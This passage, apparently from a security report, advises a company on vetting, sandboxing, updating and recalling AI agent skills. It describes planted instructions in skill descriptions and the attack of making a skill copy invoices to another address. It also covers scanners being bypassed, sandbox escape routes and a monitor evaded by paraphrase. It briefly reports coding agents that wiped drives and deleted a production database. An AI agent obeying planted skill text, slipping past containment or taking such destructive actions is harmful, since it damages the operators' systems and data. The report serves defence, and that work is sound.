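In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. That is reassuring about the program but is little evidence of its coverage, because Metere planted only the four types of fault that the criterion is designed to detect. In a second test, ten families of language models wrote 4,816 attacks, and the software blocked 76% of them. Metere says the rest contained no real fault.

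The scheme's biggest relaxation comes early, when one trusted signer has read a skill and declared it safe. The skill can then take any irreversible action on its list without asking, so a bill-paying skill could make payments nobody approved. Beta should keep its own rule for payments, whatever the skill's level. The paper is also inconsistent about undeclared actions, which the runtime blocks in one section and refers to a person in another. Beta should block these actions, since invoice-reader has no reason to pay anyone.

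### Trust tiers and OWASP's guidance

Jiang and colleagues describe four trust tiers that give a skill increasing access to the agent. At Tier 1, the model reads only the skill's name and description. At Tier 2, it reads the instructions. At Tier 3, the skill can act, but a person approves each action or a sandbox confines it. At Tier 4, the skill acts alone within preset limits. A skill that behaves well at Tier 3 can move up to Tier 4, and a single safety violation moves it down.

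Promotion for good behaviour can give more trust to a skill that later turns malicious. The cloned skills that Zenity found were harmless until they had enough downloads, so they would have been promoted before they attacked. Beta should attach a skill's good record to its hash, so that every update goes back to supervised use. Tier 1 also carries risk, because a description can contain a planted instruction.

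Beta could combine the two schemes by using Metere's level to cap the tier a skill can reach. An unverified invoice-reader would then stay at Tier 3 no matter how many invoices it had read correctly.

OWASP lists ten risks with controls for each, rather than a comparable set of levels. The nearest thing to a level is the risk tier in its proposed manifest. OWASP gives more practical advice than either scheme about the environment a skill runs in. It recommends separate credentials for each skill, network access only to named domains, and extra review for any skill that would change AGENTS.md or the agent's memory files. OWASP gives Beta sensible default controls, while Metere's levels help Beta decide when it can stop asking for approval.

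OWASP released version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on 17 August 2026. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* notes that the ten risks are ordered by stage in a skill's life, starting with authorship, and that OWASP is withholding severity ratings until it finishes a scoring system. The first risk on the list is therefore not necessarily the most urgent one for a company to address.

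### What today's runtimes enforce

In October 2026, Xia and colleagues compared the documentation and code of eight agent systems. All eight limited what an agent may do in some way, although in three the limits depended on how the operator had configured approvals or the sandbox. The table covers the five systems that Beta is most likely to use.

| Runtime | How it treats a skill's permissions | What Beta would still have to fix |
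|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Can pre-approve the tools a skill lists, and can remove others for the current turn | Its event log names the skill but not the version |
| OpenAI Codex | Applies its own permission rules, with no documented role for the skill's declarations | Its event log has the same gap |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Can pre-approve the tools a skill lists, including the command shell | Approving the shell covers far more than the skill's own script |
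| Hermes | Can pass the environment variables a skill asks for into the sandbox | Approval of changes to skills is a setting that the operator has to turn on |
| OpenClaw | Can add programs that a skill uses to its list of approved programs | By default, a skill's helper programs run without asking |

In Claude Code, listing tools in a skill's header lets the agent use them without approval but doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. If invoice-reader listed only a file reader, the agent could still use the shell while following the skill's instructions, subject to the normal permission rules. In the Deep Agents configuration that Xia and colleagues tested, the list had no effect on permissions.

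Since the Plugin4Shell fixes, Claude Code and Codex also check a plugin's pinned commit. SIGIL's loader covers more of the procedure, but it is a research system. For now, Beta would have to write its own program to carry out the eight steps, checking each skill before copying it into the folder the runtime scans.

### Who should do the vetting

One view is that registries should vet skills for everyone. If 1,000 companies install invoice-reader and a proper review takes four hours, one review by the registry saves nearly 4,000 hours. A registry can also compare uploads, which no single customer can do. The main drawback is that one mistake by the registry affects all of those customers. A registry also doesn't know that Beta's agent can make payments, and a publisher it bans can move to another registry.

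Automated vetting is error-prone. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past every scanner it tried. The company recommends using a curated catalogue, fixing the versions and controlling who can publish. This vetting is stronger but leaves fewer skills to choose from.

Mend.io argues that each consumer should verify skills for itself. Skills arrive as files, so most companies can check them in the repository where they already review changes, require approvals and pin versions. The consumer also knows what its agent can access and what the skill is for. The argument is sound, though Mend.io sells tools for this kind of repository. The main drawback is that consumers repeat each other's work, and a small company may have nobody who can do it. Signed summaries from a shared auditor would help, but the company would then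 be relying on someone else's vetting.

Adversa AI, which sells security products, recommends relying mainly on containment. It advises companies to list their installed skills, isolate them and narrow their credentials before spending money on scanning, because some harmful skills will always get through. It examined nine public incidents with AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted production database. In all nine, the agents were using legitimate tools with too much authority. No malicious skill was involved, so better vetting of skills wouldn't have helped.

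Containment also has limits. In at least three of the same incidents, the permission system was on and failed. Anthropic's documentation for its sandbox program warns that sandboxed programs share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let one escape. The sandbox also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a script may be able to name an approved site when it connects and then reach a different one.

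Monitoring what skills do with data also misses some attacks. Badhe and colleagues tested a monitor that marks sensitive data and blocks any outgoing message that contains it. The monitor stopped 200 of 250 simulated attacks. The other 50 succeeded because the model had paraphrased the data and the monitor looked only for exact text.

The main drawback of containment is that it limits what a skill can do. Beta can make the skill more useful by giving it more access, but this weakens the sandbox's protection.

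Beta should still start with containment, because it limits the damage when any other check fails, even on a skill that nobody suspects. It should also run the hash check from the first day, since the check adds almost no overhead. A registry's verdict is most useful for deciding which skills aren't worth reviewing.

### Each load and each update

An approval covers the contents Beta reviewed, so the runtime has to hash the folder every time it loads the skill. It should read the files into memory once, hash that copy and load the same copy. If it hashes the files on disk and then opens them again, another program could swap them in between.

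The same applies to any outside page whose hash Beta has recorded. Adversa AI recommends treating a missing page or an unexpected redirect as a failed check. If Beta changes its agent's model, it should repeat the trial run, since the new model may follow a planted instruction that the old one did not.

OWASP advises companies to require a signature and a person's approval for every update. The reviewer should see what changed between versions, starting with any new permissions, packages or addresses. OWASP also recommends a "freeze" mode, in which an agent doesn't pick up changes to its skills while it runs.

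Badhe and colleagues tested how much of this review a program can do, using 100 harmless updates and 100 malicious ones. Eighty of the malicious updates changed the publisher, a dependency, a tool or a permission, which the program found by comparing the two versions. The other twenty changed only the instructions. For those, the program measured how similar the old and new text were and flagged any update whose similarity fell below a threshold.

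At a threshold of 0.80, the program caught all 100 malicious updates but also flagged 37 harmless ones. At 0.70, it still caught all 100 and flagged only five harmless ones. The lower threshold worked because none of the twenty rewritten skills scored above 0.46. A careful attacker would change much less, and one new sentence telling the agent to copy each invoice to another address could leave a long SKILL.md with a score close to 1. Beta should use the score to decide what to read first, but should still have someone read every changed line.

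The reviewer also has to see the text that the runtime will install. Xia and colleagues found that Hermes couldn't show a proper preview when an agent proposed to rewrite a whole skill, but still installed the new text if the approver agreed. Beta's runtime should store the hash of the version that the reviewer read and install only that version.

### Revocation and recall

Revocation withdraws trust from a skill that Beta has already approved. OWASP recommends being able to revoke a signing key, a single version or an entire publisher. The runtime checks the revocation list whenever it loads a skill, and can cache the list for a limited time.

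Beta has to choose how long the runtime may use its copy of the revocation list. If the limit is 24 hours, the runtime could keep loading a revoked skill for up to a day. If the limit is ten minutes, a short outage at the list's host stops all work that depends on skills. A day is probably acceptable for the container without credentials. For an agent that can make payments, Beta should use a much shorter limit and stop loading skills when the copy expires.

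A check at loading time doesn't help if the agent has already loaded the skill and is still running. Metere considers this an open problem and suggests removing the skill at the next permission check. The runtime should end the session and start a new one without the skill, rather than only delete its files, because the model has already read the instructions and may have acted on them.

A recall also has to find everything the skill left behind. Suppose Alpha discovers that its agent copied harmful code into invoice-reader 1.0.0. Beta blocks the hash, which catches exact copies, and then has more to do:

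1. Search its inventory for skills that depend on invoice-reader.
2. Search its provenance records for skills that its own agent wrote after reading invoice-reader, and then for skills the agent wrote after reading those.
3. Compare the remaining skills with the harmful code, in case someone pasted it in without leaving a record.
4. Find every run that loaded invoice-reader, and replace all the credentials that were in reach.
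5. Compare AGENTS.md and the agent's memory files with copies from before the installation, and remove anything the skill added.

The fourth task requires knowing which version each run used. The event logs of Claude Code and Codex don't record this, so if Beta moved from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 mid-month, it would have to treat every run that month as suspect. Beta can prevent this by having its own checking program log the skill's hash at every load. Copilot's command-line version keeps the text of the skills it loads, which shows which instructions each run used.

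The second task may reveal skills that Beta has passed on to others. Suppose Beta's agent wrote a travel-claims skill after reading invoice-reader, and Beta published the new skill. Beta should quarantine its own copy and inspect it. If it contains the harmful code, Beta has to revoke that version and warn the companies whose agents installed it.
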